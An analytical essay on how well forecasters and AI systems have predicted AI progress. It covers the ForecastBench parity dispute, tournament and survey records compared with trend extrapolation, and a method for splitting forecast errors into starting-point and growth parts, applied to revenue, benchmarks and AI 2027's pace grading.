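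Over 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the average gain for the institute's standard set of models was 0.0012, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to what happened by about 0.1%. The gain did not grow as newer models replaced older ones. The average gain for 23 superforecasters was 0.091, equivalent to about 9.5%.

The result for models is based on over 370,000 forecasts, but the result for superforecasters comes from a single round. In the preprint's comparison of the two groups on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.177), so the superforecasters' true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Most of the standard models also lacked the tools that outside teams give their systems. Those outside systems had a slightly higher average gain of 0.004, but excluding their best round reduces it to roughly zero.

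This method works for groups but not for ranking individuals. The preprint also reports a regression for each model, like the earlier one on departures from trend but with the market price in place of the trend. When the questions were split in half at random, the regression's rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. Most rounds had far more questions than any forecaster has answered about AI, so individual slopes on AI questions are likely to be very uncertain.

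### The dispute over parity

In early 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended ForecastBench's past trend in a straight line and estimated that AI systems would match the superforecasters in March 2027. When they fitted the line to the Brier Index instead of the Brier score, the date moved to May 2027. In July, the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that parity with the best human forecasters was about six months away. Later that month, the institute announced that AI systems had probably already reached parity.

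The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, names systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions in some ways the better test of human-like forecasting because they often require judgment about unusual events.

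The evidence for parity is a set of p-values from tests of whether each system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. They are 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. By Dominus's confidence intervals, the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions would have to reach about 0.024 to be significant. The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price is only 0.017, so the test could miss even a substantial difference in skill.

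The institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The AI systems and the superforecasters have answered entirely different questions. On market questions, they are compared through their scores relative to the market, which is fair only if the market was about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have since begun to use good AI forecasts, beating the price by the same margin would now take more skill.

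Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasts came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated, whereas its superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It cites experiments in which teams did better than individuals. The objection is fair if the claim is about superforecasters at their best, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim about the median forecast in ForecastBench.

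It also questions whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repeat market prices. Bastani and colleagues had reported that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying alone doesn't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, since copying the due-date price would score only 72.3. Cassi may still have started from the price and improved on it, as some superforecasters did. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

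Good Judgment's other evidence is a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Interest-rate decisions are a narrow subject with unusually well-informed markets, so we can't infer much from the test about the rest of ForecastBench.

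Metaculus provides a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. On 93 shared questions in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals outperformed a team of the ten best AI systems. The AI team scored −20.0 relative to the professionals (95% confidence interval −28.6 to −11.4), where zero means equal accuracy. But that tournament was about a year before the institute's announcement. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a later review of Metaculus's evidence, reports that the professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems on the Metaculus leaderboard.

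Even the published index can mislead readers who compare different dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, gives the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. It fell because the average difficulty of the resolved questions, which is part of everyone's index, had risen by 37%. AI systems did improve. In April the best one was slightly below the score for copying the due-date price, then 76.3, while in August Cassi was about four points above it.

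The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. If people and AI systems answer the same market questions at the same time, the comparison will no longer depend on the market being equally hard to beat in both years. More shared questions would also help, because even a head-to-head comparison would have trouble detecting a gap as small as the current one with only 57 resolved market questions answered by humans. Good Judgment says that repeating the 2024 format would only produce another baseline that goes out of date, and it wants continuously updated forecasts on questions chosen by decision-makers.

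## How forecasters of AI progress have done against simple extrapolation

Because ForecastBench shows participants a market price, Dominus could work out what copying that price would have scored. Forecasting records on AI progress rarely include the equivalent score for extending a trend. The main exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute later scored two simple algorithms on the tournament's questions, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

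### A tournament that scored the trend

The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. The institute's report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025.

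Individual participants failed to beat either the no-change algorithm or the trend-extrapolation algorithm, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. That gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no such evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

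The participants found it much easier to beat the public than to beat a trend line. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Among the tournament's own groups, the most and least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was too small to be significant.

The overall scores hide a large difference on AI. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams), and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

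| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But the experts' lead over the superforecasters doesn't show that the experts beat the trend. They would look skilled if a trend forecast with a realistic uncertainty band had given the same outcomes a 10% chance, but not if it had given them a 40% chance.

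The institute's summary gives the algorithms' results only for all 38 questions together. According to the summary, they did well partly because many questions concerned rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmarks. Suppose participants have an average error of 1.0 on every kind of question, while the trend algorithm has an average error of 0.8 on 34 questions about other subjects and 2.0 on four about AI. The algorithm's overall average error is 0.93, which is lower than the participants', even though its error on AI questions is twice theirs.

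Outside AI, a simple algorithm could have an advantage over human forecasters in areas such as climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million, so a forecast near zero would have been more accurate than either. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

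On the three AI benchmarks, scores rose even further than the participants expected, so a forecast of no change almost certainly did worse than theirs. The trend algorithm is harder to judge, because its forecast would have depended heavily on which earlier scores it used, and MATH had very few.

### Too little history to extend

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist whose group created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts for it and three other benchmarks through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. He reviewed the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best MATH score in mid-2022 was 50.3%, so high that the forecasters had considered it very unlikely.

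Hypermind's interface may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. One contestant pointed out in the discussion of the review that it limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. The contestant thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the MMLU result. A wider forecast probably would not have helped on MATH, where the contestant was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above the 95th percentile of their forecast.

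Steinhardt had expected less progress too, and he thought the typical machine learning researcher would have predicted even less. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Another reader of the review noted that the only earlier results had come from GPT-2 and GPT-3, two OpenAI language models, and that researchers had tested them differently.

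A line through those two results would have been almost useless because it rose too slowly. A line from the low early scores to 50.3% is too steep, since it climbs by nearly half the scale in about a year and would reach 100% in roughly one more. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts just after this jump, so two evaluators could have judged their MATH forecasts against very different trends.

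In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts for MATH and MMLU. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compared them with forecasts from Hypermind, Metaculus and the tournament's participants. Like a peer score, this comparison does not show whether any of the forecasts beat the trend.

### Metaculus and the uniform guess

Metaculus's review of its own AI record used many more questions. It included the 64 yes-or-no questions described earlier and 88 numerical ones, on which 1,114 users had made 13,683 predictions. On the numerical questions, the community's forecast had an average CRPS of 0.096, while a uniform guess over each question's permitted range scored 0.172, which gives the community a skill score of 0.44. Metaculus resampled the questions and put the probability that luck could explain the difference below 0.1%.

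Anna could get a skill score above 0.44 just by extrapolating the trend. Suppose the top score on a benchmark is 40% and has been rising by 10 points a year. A question asks what it will be next year and allows any answer from 0 to 100%. Anna extends the trend and forecasts 50%, and the outcome is 52%. With the range scaled to 1, her CRPS is 0.02 and the uniform guess's is 0.084, so her skill score is 0.76.

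Metaculus also averaged scores over the whole time each question was open, so each forecast counted in proportion to how long it stood. Users could revise their forecasts as new results appeared, so part of the community's advantage may come from reading the news. A fair trend baseline would have to be updated on the same dates. The questions covered laws, company strategies and research funding as well as AI capabilities, and many of these have no obvious trend.

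A separate Metaculus tournament covered only measurable indicators of AI progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), the foundation that commissioned the tournament's questions in 2019, analyzed the 69 of 111 that had clear outcomes by June 2023. The analysis used Metaculus's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to users with better records.

The average logarithmic score was 0.701, where a uniform guess scores zero and higher is better. If the logarithms are to base 2, as in Metaculus's usual formula, the forecast typically gave the outcome about 1.6 times as much probability as the uniform guess did. The average over all numerical questions on the site was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. The gap is partly because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before the outcome, which is unusual for Metaculus.

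About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a uniform guess. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds would fall short of 100%, because unlikely outcomes sometimes occur. For the sum of two dice, such a forecaster would beat a uniform guess on only two throws in three. In the discussion of the analysis, its author agreed that forecasters should be compared with a better-informed baseline where one exists, and explained that a uniform guess had seemed the best available for these questions. For indicators with several years of data, a trend forecast would have been a better choice.

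The forecasts showed no overall bias because overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that. If they had only misjudged the overall speed of AI progress, their errors should have been in the same direction in every category.

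Some of these errors provide little information about AI. The largest misses on computing power came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics processors, probably due to supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research.

The forecasters' accuracy did not change with the time between a question's closing and its outcome. Knowledge of the initial state should help less as that time grows, so this result is no sign that the forecasters relied on such knowledge. It is weak evidence, though, because there were only 69 questions and Open Philanthropy measured accuracy against the uniform guess. It would be better to test whether the forecasters' lead over a trend forecast shrank as that time grew.

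### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked about indicators that had moved quickly. It had five questions about benchmarks, four about OpenAI's risk ratings, one about revenue and one about public concern. AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mostly through X and its newsletter. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so the group was unusually bullish.

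The organizers did not score a trend forecast. The last column of the table shows the range of gains over the year that a trend forecast could have predicted and still come at least as close to the outcome as the median forecast did. Gains are measured from the starting values before o3.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome | Gain needed to match the median |
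|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 | 19 to 33 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 | 27 points or more |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 | 36 to 61 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 | 38 to 39 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, Anna's gain of 24 points is well inside the range, so the trend was more accurate than the median forecast. Respondents who overshot gave sensible reasons. They argued that the new reasoning models suited programming tasks, that companies were working hard to raise this score, and that benchmarks usually saturate soon after scores begin to climb steeply. Epoch AI thinks these arguments are broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up closer to 90%.

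Extrapolating the trend may also have been more accurate than the median forecast on Cybench. Among the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, some had not extended the existing trend because they expected the problems to be hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking ability. Both groups expected slower progress than the benchmark showed. A line rising by 27 points a year would have matched the median forecast. A rise of 17 points would have been enough from the 45% that a US government institute had already measured.

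On OSWorld, the median forecast probably did better than a straight-line extrapolation. A straight line would have matched it only if the best score had been rising by at least 36 points a year, enough to go from zero to 24.5% in about eight months. FrontierMath was only about a month old when o3 arrived, so it had no trend worth extending. The RE-Bench respondents who extrapolated reached different answers, apparently because they used different data. An extrapolation would have had to land within 0.03 of the outcome to match the median forecast.

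The median forecast may therefore have beaten a straight line on two or three of the five benchmarks and lost on one or two. The count is rough, and some of the outcomes are uncertain by more than the median's error. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, o3 scored about 24% in OpenAI's own test but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests.

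Knowledge of a benchmark's contents did not always help either. The writer of Epoch AI's review had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% in 2025 and thought 75% a reasonable forecast, expecting AI to solve most of the undergraduate and graduate-level problems. Those made up about three quarters of the benchmark. But the difficulty levels did not predict well which problems AI could solve, partly because models can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

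Respondents' 80% intervals were about the right width on average, with 81% of them containing the outcome across the five benchmarks. However, fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and the OSWorld percentage may date from before Epoch AI corrected the outcome. Good coverage shows that respondents knew roughly how uncertain they were, but a trend forecast with a band based on its past errors could have done equally well.

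On one question outside the benchmarks, the median forecast was less accurate than a forecast of no change. Respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure rose only from about 0.4% in 2024 to about 0.6% in 2025. On revenue, the median forecast was more accurate than one of no change but still far too low.

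OpenAI raised its risk rating in all three areas it still rated. The median forecasts had put the probability of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training.

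### Bullish forecasters and their scores

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but their scores on the benchmark questions did not differ significantly from those of other respondents (p = 0.39). They averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. They gained where progress was faster than the median forecast, as on Cybench, and lost where it was slower, as on SWE-bench Verified.

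Staff of the AI Futures Project, whose members expect fast progress, ranked well. Among the staff who shared their names, Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 respondents, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench and on public concern, where they correctly predicted a smaller rise than others did. General optimism about AI cannot explain their result on public concern. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they predicted too much progress. The ranks compare them only with other respondents, and colleagues with worse results may have chosen not to be named.

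The same organization has also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which calls progress on this benchmark surprisingly slow. The forecast was 10.5 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 2.5 points too low.

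Cotra placed third in the 2025 survey, yet on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public predictions about that year, found that most overestimated AI's capabilities. Its author warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. That selection helps explain why these predictions were too high when the tournament participants' had been too low, so whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate AI depends on whom the evaluator includes.

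### Expert panels and the first results for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year study of forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute later corrected an error in how this report presented one question, which asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. An evaluator has to treat such answers separately, since a panelist can correctly predict what others will think of AI and still disagree with them.

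One LEAP forecast has already proved too low. The median expert predicted that the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the question will resolve at 33% or more. The median for 2026 is therefore at least 19 percentage points too low.

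An error that large is clear evidence that the experts expected too little progress on this benchmark. It is less clear that a trend forecast would have done better, because a single new model accounted for the score. If earlier models had improved slowly, a line through their results would have missed the jump too. An evaluator could settle this using the scores that were public when the experts answered.

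The early evidence for 2026 is similar. By early March, Cotra's January forecast for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviews ten qualitative forecasts five months before the end of the year. She had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a series of new AI proofs she decided she had been wrong, but when she looked more closely, the result was more ambiguous. Qualitative forecasts like this one are hard to compare with a trend because there is no series of earlier values to extend.

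The AI Digest survey for 2026 closed on 25 January but covers developments during the whole year, so its final results are not yet available.

### Which records include a trend forecast

| Record | Outcomes used | What the evaluators compared forecasters with |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 38 questions on several subjects | No change, the trend, the public |
| Steinhardt's contests | Four benchmarks | Other forecasters |
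| Metaculus's AI questions | 152 questions | 50%, or a uniform guess |
| Metaculus's AI progress tournament | 69 questions | A uniform guess |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Five benchmarks and six other questions, one without a result | Other respondents |
| LEAP on LiveCodeBench Pro | One benchmark, with a minimum outcome known | The outcome only |

Only the first record compares forecasters with a trend, and its published summary does not separate AI from the other subjects. The institute could separate them by publishing the trend algorithm's forecast and score for each AI question, and the earlier values the algorithm used. For the Olympiad, it would also need to explain what the algorithm extrapolated, since winning a gold medal is a yes-or-no outcome.

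Newer forecasts could provide a cleaner test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a wave of LEAP in which panelists predicted near-term progress on METR's time horizon. METR had already published its doubling times, so an evaluator can score the panelists against what each trend implied on the day they answered, provided METR can still measure the best models.

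## Splitting a forecast's error into starting point and growth

The median revenue forecast in the 2025 AI Digest survey was $16bn, and the outcome was $30.4bn. Part of the error came from the starting point, because the organizers had given respondents an old figure for current revenue. Forecasters can avoid this kind of error with better information about the present. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, because respondents misjudged how fast the field was moving.

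### The split

Quantities such as revenue and METR's time horizon tend to grow by a factor each year. A forecast F of such a quantity is an assumed starting value s multiplied by an assumed growth factor g. The outcome O is the true starting value S multiplied by the true growth factor G. Dividing the outcome by the forecast and taking logarithms gives

log(O / F) = log(S / s) + log(G / g)

The left side is the total error, which is positive if the forecast was too low. The first term on the right is the error in the starting point, and the second is the error in growth.

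The organizers gave the companies' combined revenue as $4.7bn, but Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4bn. With natural logarithms, the split is:

| | Median forecast | Actual | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the end of 2024 | $4.7bn | $6.4bn | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Growth factor during 2025 | 3.40 | 4.75 | 1.40 | 0.33 |
| Revenue at the end of 2025 | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.90 | 0.64 |

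The old starting figure therefore accounts for nearly half of the error when measured in logarithms, whichever mistake the evaluator corrects first. In dollars, the split depends on the order. Correcting the starting figure first raises the forecast from $16bn to $21.8bn, so the starting figure seems to account for $5.8bn of the error. Correcting growth first raises the forecast to $22.3bn, which leaves $8.1bn for the starting figure.

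Nearly all of the starting error came from OpenAI. The $4.7bn consisted of $3.6bn for OpenAI in August 2024, $1bn that Anthropic was reportedly on course to reach by the end of the year, and $0.1bn for xAI. Epoch AI's later total includes $5.5bn for OpenAI and $0.9bn for Anthropic, but leaves out xAI. Adding $0.1bn for xAI to that total makes the starting-point and growth errors equal, at 0.32 each.

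A respondent could have tried to bring the figure up to date. Binksmith and colleagues also listed OpenAI's revenue for December 2023 ($1.6bn) and June 2024 ($3.4bn). If revenue had kept growing at its December-to-August rate, it would have reached $5.4bn by the end of 2024, very close to the true figure. But at the slower June-to-August rate, it would have reached only $4.0bn.

An error in the starting point matters less over longer periods. If respondents had underestimated growth by the same factor for a second year, the growth error would have doubled to 0.67 while the starting error stayed at 0.31. The starting error's share of the total would have fallen from 48% to 32%.

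For a benchmark score, which has a ceiling, the evaluator can subtract instead of dividing. On Cybench, respondents saw a starting score of 35% when the true best was 45%, and their median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. Ten of those points came from the low starting score, and the other ten came from growth, because the median forecast implied a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 37.

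### Whether respondents multiplied the figure they saw

The revenue split assumes that respondents treated $4.7bn as revenue at the end of 2024 and multiplied it by a growth factor. Many of them cited growth rates of two to three times a year, but this supports the assumption only weakly, because those rates give $9.4bn to $14.1bn and the median forecast was higher.

The organizers said that OpenAI's figure dated from August, and some respondents may have noticed. Suppose they treated the whole $4.7bn as an August figure and projected it forward 16 months. Reaching $16bn then takes growth of 2.5 times a year, in the middle of the range respondents mentioned. At that rate, revenue would have been $6.4bn at the end of 2024, the true figure, so the starting error would be zero and all of the miss would come from growth.

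Other respondents may have added figures instead of multiplying them. The organizers mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6bn in revenue for 2025 and noted that this implied a higher annualized figure by December. A respondent could have started from that number and added a few billion for the other two companies.

Some people may also have misread the question and forecast total revenue for the year. If revenue had grown at a steady percentage rate from $6.4bn to $30.4bn, the total for 2025 would have been about $15.4bn, so a forecast of $16bn would have been almost right. Epoch AI doubted that this explained much. Of the 33 explanations respondents gave, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. The other 22 were too vague to tell.

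The old figure therefore caused about half of the error if respondents multiplied it, and possibly much less if they didn't. Epoch AI's main conclusion doesn't depend on whether they did. If respondents had tripled the true starting figure, they would have forecast $19.2bn, still far below the outcome. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, and few respondents seem to have expected growth close to that.

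The starting figure also affects whether the median forecast beat the trend. The median's skill score was 0.12 against a trend forecast that tripled $4.7bn, but −0.29 against one that tripled $6.4bn. The second baseline is unfair if the newer revenue figures were not public when people answered, and Epoch AI describes its total as having the benefit of hindsight.

### What respondents did with the news about o3

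The o3 announcement raised the starting point on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among earlier respondents and about 10 points too high among later ones. The outcome was 40.7%, so the medians must have been roughly 11% and 51%.

The earlier group expected a gain of about 9 points from the score they knew, and the later group expected about 27. When growth is measured in points, the announcement seems to have changed how much growth people expected as well as their starting value. If the earlier group had corrected only its starting value, it would have forecast 33%, 8 points too low. That is about as accurate as the later group's forecast, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from knowing the current score.

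This reading depends on measuring growth in points. On the odds scale used for S-shaped trends, the earlier group's forecast implied that the odds would grow about sixfold. The same growth from 24% leads to about 65%, which is much too high. The later group expected the odds to grow only 3.3-fold, so on this scale the announcement lowered expectations of growth. When a score starts as low as 2%, the split can't show which description is better.

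Whatever scale is used, the comparison also has the problem that the later respondents were different people, who may have been more optimistic about AI to begin with. Ajeya Cotra and some other well-known researchers shared their forecasts publicly, and Binksmith and colleagues think this may have led some of the researchers' followers to take the survey. If those followers mostly responded in the later weeks, their general views on AI would account for part of the change.

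Questions about benchmarks on which o3 had no published score offer a partial check. For example, the starting value on Cybench did not change with the announcement, so a rise in forecasts there must have come from higher expectations of growth or from a change in who was answering. Either may also have affected the FrontierMath forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts after the announcement were generally more bullish, which suggests that something besides the FrontierMath score also changed.

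The starting score is also uncertain, because o3 scored 24% in OpenAI's tests but at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's. The outcome score also came from Epoch AI. The organizers marked OpenAI's figure as unconfirmed because they had to estimate the cost of the runs. OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The table shows how the errors split under each measurement. Positive numbers mean the forecast was too low.

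| Respondents | Total error | Start and growth, if o3 scored 24% | Start and growth, if o3 scored 18.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | +30 points | +22 and +8 | +17 and +13 |
| After o3 | −10 points | 0 and −10 | −5 and −5 |

If the lower score is correct, half of the later group's overestimate came from a starting figure that was too high. Epoch AI's review instead attributes the overestimate to people's reaction to the news. Its writer thinks he raised his own forecast too much after o3 and that many respondents did the same, though only slightly. Both explanations could be true.

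### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

The AI Futures Project used a different measure when it graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario AI 2027. For each quantity, it estimated a pace of progress, which is the progress that actually happened relative to the progress the scenario predicted. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In its simplest form, the calculation is

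pace = (O − s) / (F − s)

where s is again the starting value that the forecaster assumed. On SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% and the best score reached 74.5%, the pace was 2.5/13, or 19%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20bn against a prediction of $18bn, which is a pace slightly above 1.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at about 65%. It first combined the predictions within each category, such as compute or revenue, and then combined the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. That reason is sensible, but the headline figure depends heavily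 on how the evaluator groups the predictions.

One result also depended on which version of the forecast the project graded. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. It grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the timelines model behind the scenario. The published curve is the right one for judging the forecast as a public prediction, because readers saw it, but the central curve is better for judging the model.

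The project also converts pace into dates. AI 2027 started in April 2025, or 2025.25, and had AI taking over all coding at the beginning of 2027. The adjusted date is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

At a pace of 65%, this gives late 2027. The project expected the actual date to be somewhat later because it thought growth in training compute and in the number of researchers would slow.

### How a wrong start lowers the pace

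The formula for dates works if the starting value was right and only the growth was wrong. But AI 2027 had the wrong starting value for an important measure, "uplift", which is how much AI was speeding up AI software research. By the forecasters' own grading, uplift had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace.

This can happen even if growth was exactly as predicted. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks AI makes research 30% faster today and predicts 60% a year from now. Later evidence shows that the true figure was only 5% at the start and 35% at the end. The speedup grew by 30 percentage points, as she predicted. But the pace formula measures growth from her original 30%, so it counts only 5 of those points and gives a pace of 5/30, or 17%.

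If S is the true starting value, the formula separates into two parts:

pace = (S − s) / (F − s) + (O − S) / (F − s)

The first part is the starting error divided by the predicted gain, which in the example is −25/30. The second part is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, which is 1. Their sum is about 17%.

Similarly, after AI 2027 was published, METR released a randomized trial in which open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The scenario's forecasters then lowered their estimate of uplift at that time. In a reply to readers at the AI Futures Project, one of them wrote that they now put uplift in late 2025 at about the level they had previously estimated for early 2025, and that the grading was "arguably" too harsh on the forecast.

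Critics of *AI 2027* could easily misread the figure. The blogger behind Second Thoughts took it to mean that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that the 17% came mostly from their revised estimate of the starting level. Kokotajlo said that the line had about the expected slope but had shifted down. The blogger corrected the post.

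The difference greatly affects the predicted date. With a pace of 17%, the formula would move full automation of coding from the start of 2027 to the middle of 2035. If uplift instead reached the scenario's starting level about nine months late and then grew as predicted, full automation would also come about nine months late, around October 2027. The project never forecast a date from uplift alone, but the 17% did lower its overall pace.

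Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Uplift is hard to measure, and the authors graded themselves partly on their own estimates of it. Lowering the starting estimate without changing the final one makes growth look faster. METR's trial is a good independent reason to lower the starting estimate, but it studied open-source developers, who may benefit from AI more or less than researchers at AI companies do. The authors were also still wrong about the starting point, because they had believed that AI was already speeding up research more than it was. Lifland called this a relevant change of mind, though a different kind from deciding that growth was slower.

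An outdated starting value can also make progress look faster than it was. Revenue grows multiplicatively, so its pace is easier to interpret in logarithms. Measured from the old $4.7bn, revenue in the 2025 survey grew at 1.52 times the pace implied by the median forecast. Measured from the true $6.4bn, it grew at 1.27 times that pace.

### Later revisions

The overall grade has risen since February. The companies' valuations had moved at 44% of the predicted pace when the project graded them, but Lifland wrote in his reply to Second Thoughts that they were now about on trend. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

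In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It used 75% to calculate dates, which puts full automation of coding in mid-2027. The project again said that lower estimates of early uplift partly explained the poor result on uplift and made pace a less natural way to describe that result.

The rise from 65% to 75% isn't enough to show that progress sped up, because the method also changed. The project dropped its older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the poor result on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public AI systems and those that companies use internally. To find out how much of the rise came from faster progress, the project could apply the August method to the data it had in February.

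### Recording the assumed current value

The August update also contains a forecast that will be much easier to grade, because Kokotajlo recorded his starting value. He estimates that AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, a coding uplift of 2. Coding uplift is narrower than the research uplift in AI 2027. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thinks that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

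The starting value is very uncertain. METR's more recent study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but Kokotajlo suspects that employees overestimate the effect. With the same doubling time, a true uplift of 1.2 would put full automation 33 months away instead of 21, and an uplift of 4 would put it 13 months away. If the forecast is wrong, better measurements of uplift in mid-2026 could show whether the error came from the starting value or the doubling time.

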